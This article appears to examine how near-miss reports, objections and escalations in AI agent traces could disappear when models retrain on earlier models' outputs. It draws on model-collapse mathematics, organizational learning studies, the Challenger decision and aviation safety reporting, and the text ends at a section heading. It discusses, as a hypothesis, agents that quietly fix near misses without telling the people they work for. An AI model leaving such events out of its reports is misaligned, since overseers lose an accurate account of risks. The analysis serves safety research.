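# Loss of rare warnings and dissenting records when models retrain on their own outputs

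## Rare warnings, agent traces and retraining: the background

AI agents leave written records of their tasks, and developers use some of these records to train later models. In a few of the records, an agent gives a warning by reporting that something nearly went wrong, objecting to a plan, or stopping to ask a human to decide. When successive models train on the output of earlier ones, they tend to lose rare content, which could include these warnings.

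Suppose an engineer asks an agent to free space on a server by deleting old copies of a database. The agent writes a deletion script and, before deleting anything, has it list what it would remove. The live customer database is on the list because its name looks like a backup's. The agent takes it off the list, runs the script, and adds two sentences to its final report, saying that the script nearly removed the live database and that the misleading name is still there. The engineer gets her disk space and nothing breaks.

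An agent, in the definition that van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) give in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, performs actions, observes their effects and adapts to the feedback. The agents at issue here combine a large language model with a harness, the ordinary code that calls the model, passes its commands to tools and feeds the results back. The stored record of one agent's work on one task is a trace. It contains the messages, the actions, the tool results and the final report. (Many papers say "trajectory" or "rollout" for much the same thing.)

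The engineer's trace contains a near-miss report, a record that something almost went wrong although the outcome was acceptable. If another agent had planned the clean-up, and the others had gone ahead after the first agent wrote that the plan was unsafe, the trace would instead contain an objection. An objection, or dissenting record, is a recorded disagreement with a plan or decision that others accepted. If the first agent had stopped and handed the question to the engineer, that would be an escalation, which can go to a human or to any higher authority. The term "warning" covers all of these.

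A successor model is a model trained wholly or partly on the outputs of the model it replaces. A generation is one round of producing traces, selecting some of them and training the next model on the selection.

### From the server to the training set

A successor model can learn from the engineer's trace only if someone stores it and has the right to use it. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company trains its models on the inputs and outputs of individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, from 24 April 2026 onward unless they opt out. It excludes users on the Business and Enterprise plans, so if the engineer works under her employer's plan, GitHub does not train on the near-miss report. If she has a personal plan and hasn't opted out, GitHub may collect the outputs she accepts or modifies, her chats with the assistant and her thumbs-up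 or thumbs-down ratings. The two sentences could be collected as part of her chats, since they are not output that she would accept or modify like a line of code.

Once traces are recorded, someone chooses which ones to use for training. *Orchard* (2026), an open-source project for training agents, used a server between agent and model to record every call, input and output, so a remark in a final report would not be lost at that stage. The researchers then ran each task five times with MiniMax-M2.5 and kept only the runs that completed the task. The database trace would pass this filter because the agent finished its job. An agent that had stopped to ask the engineer might well fail, depending on how the check treats an unfinished task. The 561 traces they kept yielded 4,537 input-output training pairs, or about eight per trace, and a warning in a final report would appear in one of those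 eight.

Selection can be much stricter than that. *CoTrace* (2026) describes experiments that improved a model and its harness together. With a small model, a filter that kept only winners left 2, 3 and 2 matching traces in three successive rounds. That was too few by the recipe's own standard, and the procedure rejected all three resulting models. A looser recipe in the same paper used 149 to 308 traces a round, but every model it produced was worse than the one already in place. Another recipe started with only the winners and added fresh runs to reach 30 to 50 traces a round, which led to two accepted updates. Results like these give developers good reason to keep their training sets small and clean, and a record that appears once in several thousand traces is unlikely to end up in a set of fifty.

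### How far models train on model outputs

The practice is established among developers of the largest models, though its extent is mostly secret. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI states in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, that it generated synthetic data for its new flagship with its own models, including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. GPT-6 Astra is therefore a successor model in the sense above, even though OpenAI did not build it by modifying an earlier one. OpenAI also uses interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, subject to users' settings, but it does not specify whether it uses whole traces or pieces of them.

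It also gives no share for synthetic data or user data. The template asks for a size band, and OpenAI ticked "more than 10 trillion tokens" for text (a token is a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which a state law requires, mentions synthetic data in a single sentence. According to the European summary, OpenAI uses specialized models to add data where specialized training material is scarce, for purposes that include safety. So a developer can replenish rare material on purpose. The summary does not mention near-miss reports or indicate that OpenAI treats them as scarce material.

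Other developers disclose less. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, a Dublin research group on AI accountability, reported that by early August it had found 39 of the European summaries, that about 20 were missing, and that it could find only one from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. It found the wording unclear on subjects including synthetic data. According to AIAL's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic's summary for that model does not list the models that generated the synthetic data or the services that supplied user data. In the copy kept by ConductAtlas, a site that follows companies' terms, Anthropic's privacy policy lists as training sources users' inputs and outputs, unless users opt out, and data that Anthropic generates internally. The policy also lets Anthropic use conversations flagged for safety review even after an opt-out. That clause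 may save some unusual records, but the flag's stated aims are detecting harmful content, enforcing policy and safety research, and an agent's remark about a badly named database would not obviously trigger it.

Academic work is more open. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trains Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, in a fully closed loop. Over several generations, the model learns only from its own verified attempts at tasks such as repairing faulty code, with no stronger model involved. *EE-MCP* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It starts with traces from Claude, adds newly collected traces in each round while keeping the old ones, and restarts training from the original model every time so that errors do not accumulate. Some collections of model-generated traces are now large. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) lists one with 97,000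 records for research tasks and one with 180,000 for tool use, though many others have only a few thousand.

### Model collapse

The worry that such loops destroy rare content goes back to a 2024 paper in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In it, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues asked what would happen to later GPT models once language models had written much of the text on the internet. In their loop, a first model trains on human data and generates a dataset, a second model trains on that dataset and generates one for a third, and so on. Each step can lose something, chiefly because a dataset of limited size can miss what is rare, and the next model cannot recover what its data lack. In the phase they called early model collapse, the model begins to lose the tail, the part of a distribution made up of things that each occur rarely. In late collapse,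 the output has narrowed so far that it bears little resemblance to the original distribution.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, which they first trained further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They then had the model write the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block in the collection, which gave an artificial dataset as large as the real one. The next model learned from that dataset, and they repeated the process for nine generations, in five separate runs. They measured perplexity on real test text, where a lower score means the model predicts the text better. Training on the real collection had brought perplexity down from 115 to 34. It rose by 20 to 28 points when later generations trained without any original data. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, they found only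 minor degradation.

The experiment is now dated, and it was narrower than its fame suggests. OPT-125m was tiny even by 2024 standards. It wrote its continuations by beam search, which looks for the most probable text and so reduces rare text even before any retraining. The reported results for the language model were average perplexities and histograms of how probable the generated passages were. Over the generations, the histograms show more probable text, as the theory predicts, but also a growing amount of text that the first model would never have written, which is a different problem from losing rare text. The experiment did not track any particular rare fact from one generation to the next.

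Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, emphasized this last difference. They found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 publications, ranging from a catastrophic rise in average error to the appearance of invented content. They count the OPT-125m result as collapse in the sense that invented content appears, but not in the sense that real tail data disappears. They also argue that the catastrophic versions are unrealistic because developers rarely discard old data, but they regard the threat to the tail as real. From here on, model collapse means the loss of rare content unless another sense is named.

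The loss of rare data needs its own measurement. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish population risk, the expected error over all real data, from tail risk, the expected error over only the improbable part. Population risk can hold steady while tail risk gets worse. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) similarly describes an early phase in which average performance looks stable while models already underrepresent rare patterns. A developer who checks only whether the new model completes as many tasks as the old one could lose every near-miss report and see no change in the score.

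### Rare situations and rare responses

In the OPT-125m experiment, each generation of the model took its prompts from real Wikipedia text and wrote only the continuations. Agents are in a comparable position, because users and servers still supply the circumstances, such as a badly named database, whatever the previous model did. But each model learns its habits of response from the previous one through training.

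So a warning can be scarce because its occasion is scarce, a rare situation, or because few agents speak up when the occasion arises, a rare response. Leaving false alarms aside, the two multiply:

$$P(\text{warning}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{warning} \mid \text{situation})$$

Suppose a developer collects 100,000 traces in each generation, a size in line with the published collections, and 20 of them, or one in 5,000, contain near-miss reports. The 20 is invented, since no developer discussed here has published such a count. Very different numbers of near misses could produce that count. Agents might have come close to an accident in 25 traces and reported it in 20. Or they might have come close in 2,000 traces, reported it in 20, and fixed the mistake without reporting it in the other 1,980.

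In the first world, the agents behave well but the data are thin. Four in five of the traces that show a near miss also show an agent reporting it, so a model that learns anything from them learns to report. The danger is that all 25 drop out of the training set, leaving the successor with only what it learned elsewhere when it first meets a badly named database. In the second world, there is plenty of data, but most of it shows agents staying silent. A successor that imitated its training traces perfectly would report only one near miss in a hundred, so the engineer would be very unlikely to hear about her database even though nothing had been lost in the copying.

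The remedies differ too. Doubling the number of near-miss traces in the first world gives 40 reports and 10 silences, which adds useful examples of reporting. In the second it gives 40 reports and 3,960 silences, so reports still make up only 1% of the traces, and the developer has to change the mix by giving reports more weight or silences less. Real collections presumably fall somewhere in between, with, say, 200 near misses and one in ten reported. Objections are probably closer to the second world, since doubtful plans are common in most kinds of work and an agent that goes along with one leaves an ordinary-looking trace.

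A count of warnings cannot distinguish agents that kept quiet about a near miss from agents that never had one, because their final reports read alike. The rest of the trace can show the difference. The script's list, which includes the live database, is in the tool results whether or not the agent mentions it. A developer who wants to know how often agents report near misses has to search the tool results for them first, then check what the agents wrote.

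## How human organizations learn from near misses and dissent, and how they forget

Airlines face the same difficulty as that developer, because a flight that lands safely leaves an ordinary-looking record, whatever happened in the cockpit. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), a release on work led by Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, cites studies in which crews made at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of commercial flights. Very few of those errors end in an accident. Organizational researchers have studied for decades what people learn from such events and why they often learn nothing.

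### What a single event can teach

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) is about how organizations can learn from rare events. An airline, for example, wants to prevent fatal crashes but has had few or none to study. An organization can experience an event more richly by recording more of its details and collecting interpretations from people who saw it differently. It can also simulate experience by working out what would have followed if some small thing had gone differently. Near misses suit this second strategy because a small change is enough to turn them into accidents. For example, if the engineer's agent had skipped the listing step, the live database would have been lost.

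Near-miss records also help estimate the rate of rare accidents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clean-up script picks a live database once in 100 runs, and that the check before deletion independently fails once in 100 times. An accident then happens once in 10,000 runs. A team that has done 1,000 clean-ups has probably seen no accident, so it can't tell this process from a perfectly safe one by counting accidents alone. But it should have had about ten near misses, which are enough for a rough estimate of the accident rate if the team also tests how often the check fails.

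That reading depends on knowing about the check. March and colleagues observed that when a pilot avoids a collision, the near miss is evidence of danger and equally evidence that the airline can cope with danger. Sandman, in *Warning, or False Alarm*, explains why safety professionals and everybody else disagree about the same event. The professionals believe they know the ratio of near misses to accidents, so they expect more near misses to mean more accidents. Someone who doesn't know the ratio can reasonably conclude that the behavior seldom ends badly. People therefore learn little from a bare count of near misses. The agent's two sentences to the engineer are more useful than a count because they name a cause she can fix.

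### How organizations lose the lesson

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, argued that learning itself biases organizations towards success and the near term. An organization gets results soonest by practicing what it already does well, so it does more of that and fails less often. It also promotes people who have succeeded, and they tend to credit their own skill for results that were partly luck. Some warnings are therefore lost because the organization has improved. A team that seldom comes close to an accident has few near misses to report, and its newer members may never have seen one.

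*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) examines learning from others. Failed firms close, and people stop studying them and talking about them, so observers mostly see survivors. This makes risky practices in particular look better than they are. Suppose 100 firms bet on an untested product, and 40 earn $30 million each while 60 lose $30 million each and close. The average bold firm loses $6 million. Another 100 firms play safe and earn $5 million each. A study of the firms still in business would find, using only correct figures, that the bold firms earned six times as much as the cautious ones.

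Both of these mechanisms work on events that someone could have recorded, whereas *Organizational Silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) is about what employees know and never say. In their theory, managers centralize decisions and build few channels for bad news when they fear negative feedback, believe that staff are self-interested, and see agreement as a sign of health. Employees talk to each other and conclude that speaking up is futile or dangerous. The paper offers no measurements, but it explains how dissent can be rare in an organization where many people have doubts. It also implies that this silence perpetuates itself, because newcomers who never hear an objection learn that people there don't object.

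People can also fail to report near misses because they don't recognize them. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 46 nursing units, 33% of respondents recognized near misses correctly, and intention to report scored lowest among the aspects of learning measured. Managers can improve recognition somewhat. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, Madsen and his co-authors studied anomalies recorded on NASA's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010 and found that recognition of near misses rose when leaders stressed a project's significance and when they stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

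Some turnover can help an organization learn. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization as 50 people with beliefs about 30 facts, and a code that represented the organization's official beliefs. Members gradually adopted the code, while the code shifted towards the beliefs of members who were right more often than it was. When members adopted the code quickly, everyone soon agreed, and those with correct but unusual beliefs conformed before the code could take up what they knew. Some turnover then helped because, although recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, what they knew was less likely to be in the code already.

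### Challenger

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) is the best-known case study of an organization getting used to a warning. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the space shuttle's booster rockets against hot gas. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for, and they found more damage on later flights. Vaughan, a sociologist, showed that each time, NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, acknowledged that the risk had gone up, reviewed the evidence, judged the risk acceptable and launched again. Each safe return then counted as evidence in the next review. She called this process the normalization of deviance. In her account, people followed the rules and did not knowingly gamble, and the engineers who would later object had helped to accept the earlier damage.

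On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at the launch site, Thiokol's engineers recommended by teleconference against launching the space shuttle Challenger below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature in their flight experience. NASA managers attacked their reasoning. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, could not quantify his concern and could say only that the cold was "away from goodness". Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, overruled the engineers and sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers had objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven crew members.

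So the objection went no further, although a dozen or more people had heard it. The document sent forward recorded only the contractor's agreement. Its readers could not have detected the dissent, just as readers of an agent's final report cannot detect a near miss that the agent left out.

The commission also showed that the engineers had debated temperature using only the seven flights with O-ring damage, which had taken place in both cool and warm weather and showed no clear pattern. Adding the undamaged flights made the pattern clear. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. This suggests that an organization should keep records of uneventful operations as well as its warnings. The Flight Safety Foundation (2022) similarly advises airlines to learn from all operations, arguing that slow changes show up in everyday work before an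 unwanted event makes them obvious.

Georgetown University's news story on airline research led by Madsen reports that airlines learned from near misses only when the events fit a category already known to cause accidents. They learned little from other near misses, which might have taught them something new. The researchers' example of normalized deviance is Southwest Flight 1455, which ran through a 14-foot metal blast fence at the end of a runway in Burbank, California, in March 2000.

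### After a near miss, the next decision

Vaughan's history can't separate the effect of repeated survival from everything else going on at NASA, but experiments can. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to mission success, a near miss or failure, depending on the group. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. According to the summary for managers in *Management Insights* (2008), they also thought the near-miss manager deserved promotion more than a manager who had made the same decisions and failed. An organization that promotes on such ratings will reward decisions that avoided failure only by luck.

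The second set of experiments tested how near-miss information affects people's decisions. Participants ran a simulated mission, entering each day's operations for a vehicle whose wheels could be damaged. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph with near-miss information. That group chose the riskier option more often.

Dillon and Tinsley's participants felt less at risk after a near miss without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Surviving a hazard is evidence that it is mild, so lowering the estimate would be reasonable, but Dillon and Tinsley rejected this as a full explanation. A report of survival alone can weaken caution even among people who have the correct odds in front of them.

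People's tendency to judge a decision by its outcome is robust. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a classic 1988 experiment on how people judge medical decisions, with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Participants again rated the same decision more favorably when it turned out well.

Whether a near miss makes people complacent depends partly on how people tell the story. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told participants about a hurricane threat. Those who also learned of an earlier near miss with no bad consequences were more optimistic and less likely to protect themselves than people who learned nothing about the past or whose near-miss story included conspicuous negative information. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon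 and Cronin, 2012) studied the same difference with hurricanes and with oil rigs in the path of a storm. People who remember a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen become complacent, while those who remember it as a disaster that almost happened take action. The engineer's agent wrote the second kind of story, whereas a trace in which an agent takes the live database off the list without comment is the first kind.

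### Failures that organizations remember

The best evidence that warnings can last, contrary to the evidence so far, comes from orbital launches. In *Failing to Learn*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used data from 1957 to 2004 to separate the effects of past successes and past failures on the later performance of launch organizations. They found that organizations learned more effectively from failures than from successes, and that knowledge from failure depreciated more slowly. The size of a failure and the organization's prior experience also affected how well it learned.

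Depreciation has a precise sense in research of this type. A common approach treats knowledge as a stock that decays and that new experience refills:

$$K_t = \lambda K_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here $K_t$ is the stock in year $t$, $e_t$ is that year's new experience, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share that survives from one year to the next. If $\lambda$ were 0.9 for failures and 0.7 for successes (invented values), an organization would retain 35% of what it learned from a failure after ten years, compared with 3% of what it learned from a success. In these terms, Madsen and Desai found a higher $\lambda$ for failures.

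Rarity alone does not determine what an organization forgets. Launch failures are much rarer than successes, but the lessons from failures lasted longer.

The failures attracted attention. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), a University of Colorado Denver release on the study, describes space launches as a field in which failures are high-profile and hard to conceal. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, investigators went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews, according to *Making the Most of Failure* in strategy+business. An inquiry on that scale can lead to redesigned parts and new procedures, which later staff will follow even if they have never heard of the accident. Before Columbia, foam had regularly struck shuttles during ascent, but those missions came home. According to *Management Insights*,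 NASA's engineers and managers appear to have seen less risk in the foam after each one.

That contrast limits the finding's scope, because Madsen and Desai compared failures with successes, and a near miss is formally a success. Their result shows that organizations remember disasters, but not that they would remember a two-sentence remark about a disaster avoided. Objections are probably remembered even less, unless a disaster proves them right, as happened with Boisjoly's.

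The knowledge may also stay within the organization that gained it, so that a new company has to learn some of it again. SpaceX lost its first three Falcon 1 rockets before one reached orbit. The Space Review's *All things old are new again* argues that some of the causes resembled those of failures on launch vehicles first flown decades earlier.

### Keeping the reports apart

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System exists to keep safety warnings from staying inside one airline. AOPA, the American pilots' association, traces the system to the crash of TWA Flight 514 on approach to Dulles airport, which killed all 92 people on board. The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic controllers. Another airline had already warned its own pilots about a similar near miss but had not told anyone else.

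Anyone who sees something unsafe can send in a report, including pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, pays for the system but has NASA run it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Staff remove names and other identifying details and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter as proof of filing.

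Reporters also get some protection from penalties. The FAA does not use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the agency learns of a violation by another route, it will still find against the pilot but will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it to NASA within ten days, and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. This reverses the problem Morrison and Milliken describe, because a pilot who has made a mistake has a selfish reason to write it down.

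At least two analysts, typically retired pilots and controllers, read each report. They send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA or whoever else can fix them, publish a newsletter of anonymous stories for pilots, and put a selection of the reports in a searchable public database. Each report joins a collection of others like it, and analysts read it for what it describes, however rare, without weighing it against the thousands of flights that day on which nothing happened.

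The collection is a poor measure of how often near misses happen. Shostack + Friends' *Airline Close Calls* discusses a New York Times analysis which found that near misses in the database had more than doubled in a decade, with no way to tell whether flying had become more dangerous or reporting more common. A count of reports again combines how often situations arise with how often people respond to them. It is also impossible to say how much the system has improved safety. AOPA credits it with hundreds of improvements and notes a fall of about 65% in the rate of fatal airline accidents, but airlines changed much else over the same years.

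### Where the comparison with retraining holds, and where it breaks

Two of these mechanisms, selection by outcome and turnover, apply to models with little change. A developer who trains only on traces of completed tasks resembles Denrell's observer of surviving firms, and an evaluator who scores agents on results will rate a lucky agent the way Dillon and Tinsley's participants rated the lucky manager. Replacing one model with the next is like replacing a whole workforce at once with recruits who learned the work partly from their predecessors' records. Turnover helped in March's simulation because newcomers brought beliefs from outside, but a successor model that learns mostly from its predecessor's output brings few.

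Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022) argued in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* that a firm that hands decisions to algorithms risks having less variety in its routines and less knowledge of why they work, and that both losses worsen the myopia Levinthal and March described. Their paper is theoretical, concerns people losing practice, and appeared before agents that write long reports were common. Such reports can record reasons as well as decisions, which weakens the argument somewhat if someone keeps those reasons.

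People, unlike models, can learn a great deal from one event. March and colleagues found an event critical because of its place in history, its place in the development of people's beliefs and its power as a metaphor, and did not list how often it happens. The Challenger accident alone changed how a generation of engineers thought about launch decisions. In ordinary training, a trace's influence is roughly proportional to its length, so a terrifying near miss among 100,000 traces has no more influence than a routine trace of the same length. People make up for an event's rarity by going back to it. Columbia's investigators held more than 200 interviews after a single accident, and each one added to the record. A developer can likewise add material about a rare event or, as NASA does with pilots' reports, reserve space for rare records.

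People also often underweight rare events when they learn the odds from their own repeated choices. *Humans as intuitive classifiers* explains this by assuming that people pick whatever worked best in the most similar past situations. In one example, a player is on the 64th round of a game with an occasional large loss. A player who has just suffered a loss has fewer than five similar rounds to go on and is likely to underweight the rare loss. A player with no recent loss has about 44 similar rounds and isn't likely to underweight it.

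Retraining is also riskier because thousands of agents running on one model don't differ from each other the way employees do. Thiokol's objections came from particular engineers who knew the joints and kept objecting after their managers had given way. If a model objects to unsafe plans one time in a hundred, every copy objects at that rate, and a round of training that lowers the rate lowers it for all of them at once.

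## How chance alone removes rare records from one model generation to the next

A round of training can lower a model's rate of warnings even when nobody selects against them, because a model writes a limited number of traces and a rare kind of warning may by chance appear in few or none of them. Three assumptions isolate this effect. The first is replacement, meaning that each generation trains only on the newest model's outputs. The second is that training fits the data perfectly, so a model whose training set has near-miss reports in one trace in 5,000 also writes them in one trace in 5,000. The third is that every trace goes into the next training set. Developers don't work quite like this, but the case gives a baseline for the losses that occur without selection.

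### The chance of drawing none

Suppose that a type of record makes up a share $p$ of what a model writes, and that the next training set contains $n$ fresh traces. Each trace lacks the type with probability $1-p$, so all of them lack it with probability

$$P(\text{absent}) = (1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, uses the same formula to describe how words disappear from a body of text that models keep rewriting. If one trace in 5,000 is a near-miss report, a training set of 50 traces has a 99% chance of containing none. The chance falls to 37% for 5,000 traces, about 2% for 20,000, and about two in a billion for 100,000. The risk depends on $np$, the expected number of copies, so training on a random twentieth of the traces carries the same risk as having agents write a twentieth as many warnings.

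In this simple case, once a type of record is missing from the training data, it stays missing in later generations unless it is added from another source, such as old records that the developer puts back in. A model that fits its data perfectly gives the missing type a probability of zero, so neither it nor any model trained on its output ever produces that type.

### How long a line of copies lasts

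A type's share changes over several generations because each new model adopts whatever share chance produced in its training data. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a type lasts in this process. Let $L$ be the number of copies in the first training set. The count in the next set follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $L/n$. The new count sets the probability for the following round. If there are 20 reports at first, the expected count is still 20 after any number of generations, but the count in any single run drifts up and down, and once it reaches zero it stays there.

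It is easier to see how long this takes if we treat each copy as the founder of a family line. For counting purposes, a perfectly fitted model writes each new trace by copying a random trace from its training data. Each of the $n$ draws picks a given trace with probability $1/n$, so a trace has one copy, or child, on average. The number of children very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare independent events. About 37% of traces therefore have no children, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more.

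A line lasts $k$ rounds if at least one child founds a line that lasts the remaining $k-1$. If each child's line does so with probability $s$, the number of successful children is also Poisson, with an average of $s$, and the chance of having at least one is $1-e^{-s}$. Every line lasts zero rounds, so the calculation starts at 100%. Applying the rule repeatedly gives 63% for one round, 47% for two and 37% for three. Suresh and colleagues define the same sequence as

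$$g_1 = 1, \qquad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

and prove that $g_k$ lies between $1/k$ and $3/k$. When a type starts with $L$ copies, the first round produces about $L$ children, and each child's line must then last another $k-1$ rounds, which happens with probability $g_k$. The type therefore survives $k$ generations with probability of about $1-e^{-Lg_k}$.

The proof in the paper gets there by algebra on the binomial counts, working back from the last generation to the first, and it also bounds the error. For a type that starts with $L$ copies among $n$ samples,

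$$1-e^{-Lg_k} \;\le\; P(\text{survives}) \;\le\; 1-\left(1-\frac{3L^2}{n}-\frac{3kL}{n}\right)e^{-Lg_k}$$

With 20 copies in 100,000 traces and ten generations, the expression in brackets is 0.982, and the two bounds differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So the approximation is practically exact for rare records in large collections. The value of $g_{10}$ is 0.172, which gives these survival probabilities, along with those for other numbers of generations:

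| Copies at the start | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 27% | 16% | 9% |
| 5 | 99% | 79% | 58% | 37% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 97% | 84% |

The rarest types disappear first, as the usual account of model collapse predicts, and the time a type lasts grows roughly in proportion to its starting count. A type with one copy is more likely than not to be gone by the second generation. The same is true of a type with five copies by the thirteenth generation, and of one with 20 copies by about the fifty-sixth. A type with 100 copies has a better than 99.9% chance of lasting 20 generations. For comparison, the OPT-125m experiment stopped at the ninth generation.

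These numbers can help a developer tell whether chance explains a loss. Suppose a training set starts with 20 near-miss reports and none remain three generations later. Under the simple model, chance alone would cause this in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs. Something else is almost certainly removing the reports, such as the choice of training traces or the way the model writes.

### The particular warning disappears before the class

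How long a warning lasts depends on what counts as the same warning. Suppose that the 20 near-miss reports in 100,000 traces all concern different hazards, and that one of those hazards is the engineer's database with a name like a backup's. There are then 20 near-miss reports to start with, but only one about the misleading name. That report has a 37% chance of being absent from the next training set and an 84% chance of being gone after ten generations.

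The class has a 97% chance of surviving to the tenth generation, but on average only about three of the original 20 warnings still have copies by then. The expected total is still 20, because the surviving lines have multiplied to about six copies each. The successor still reports near misses, but mostly the same few, and a developer who monitored only the number of reports would probably notice nothing. The standard deviation of the total after ten generations is about 14, so a count of 8 or 35 would be unremarkable, and neither would be much help in estimating how many different hazards the reports cover.

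Riis argues that models often lose the longer contexts that let them reproduce a distinctive phrase, while the individual words survive. To illustrate this, he fitted a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. The model wrote 120,000 tokens, he fitted a new model to those, and he repeated the process for ten generations. Rare three-word sequences vanished, so the model increasingly fell back on shorter contexts and its text became more generic. A warning could decay in the same way, from naming the database and explaining why the script picked it to advising the engineer to check her backups. The generic sentence would still count as a warning, but it would be much less useful to her.

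Chance can also change the share of near misses that agents report, even when the number of near misses stays steady. Suppose each generation's traces include 25 near misses, and agents in the first generation report 20 of them. The share reported starts at 80% and changes at random until agents report either all near misses or none. Suresh and colleagues show that the probability of ending at zero is one minus the starting share, so reporting dies out in 20% of runs and becomes universal in the other 80%. If agents instead start by reporting 20 of 2,000 near misses, reporting dies out in 99% of runs.

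Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) put limits on how long this takes in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* They study a model that picks the next token in a given context. The same mathematics applies to an agent choosing between reporting a near miss and staying silent. They use the term total collapse for the end state, in which the model always gives the same response in that context. Their lower bound on the average time to reach it is about 16 generations for the 25 near misses and about 80 for the 2,000. They also note that when there are many contexts, each has few samples, so any single context collapses fairly quickly. Agents meet many kinds of hazard, most of them rarely, so 25 examples of one kind may be more than a model would usually have.

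### Drift in genes, words and models

Population geneticists have long known this process as Wright–Fisher drift. Each generation of a fixed-size population draws its genes at random from the one before, and rare variants disappear although nothing selects against them. Riis proves that retraining follows the same process exactly when model output replaces the whole body of text in each generation. Reali and Griffiths showed in 2010 that a chain of idealized learners who pass on word frequencies also follows it, and used this to explain why rarer words die out sooner. Crutchfield and Whalen (2012), in *Structural Drift*, applied the idea to chains of learners in general, using the game of Telephone, in which each player whispers to the next what they think they heard.

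Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, lists four earlier papers that equated model collapse, or something close to it, with drift. The preprint, for which Anthropic's models wrote the code and first draft under his direction, uses a standard measure from genetics called diversity, the probability that two records drawn at random are of different types. In the simple case, diversity shrinks on average by a factor of $1-1/n$ per generation. With $n = 100{,}000$ traces per generation, ten generations reduce diversity by 0.01%, but 84% of the warnings that began with a single copy disappear. Diversity is almost useless for detecting the loss of rare types because common types dominate it, for much the same reason that population risk can hold steady while tail risk gets worse.

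The earlier bounds from Seddik and colleagues have a similar limitation. They show that total collapse takes between about $n$ and about $n^2$ generations on average, and their simulations suggest that the average is nearer $n$. For 100,000 traces, total collapse is therefore tens of thousands of generations away unless one type already dominates, but this doesn't predict when the reports about misleading database names will vanish. Suresh and colleagues compared the two results for a single type that starts with 20 copies in 100,000 traces. After ten generations, the older bounds put the probability that the type is still present, without having taken over completely, between 0.08% and 100%. The newer bounds put its probability of survival at 97%.

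The two papers agree that in the very long run a single type takes over, and that each type's chance of doing so equals its original share. Near-miss reports that start as one in 5,000 records would therefore die out in all but one run in 5,000, and in that run the model would write only near-miss reports.

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) drops the assumption that each generation has the same amount of data. It treats retraining as a random walk in which the size of each step depends on the number of samples. If successive models estimate an average from $n_1, n_2, n_3, \dots$ samples, each round adds $1/n_t$ to the variance of the estimate. The total added variance grows without limit if the sample size is constant, but stays finite if the sample size grows faster than in proportion to the number of generations, for example by doubling each time.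 When the estimates are substantially biased, the data have to grow faster still.

If the training set doubles each generation, each copy of a rare warning leaves two copies on average in the next generation instead of one. By the same family-line reasoning, a warning with a single copy then has about an 80% chance of never dying out. Collections of agent traces have grown, so chance may do less damage in practice than the table suggests. However, a developer who collects twice as many traces but still trains on a few hundred gains nothing, because the training set itself must grow. Kanabar and Gastpar (2025), in *Model non-collapse*, derive comparable error bounds for accumulation, in which all earlier batches stay available.

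### How trained models depart from the simple case

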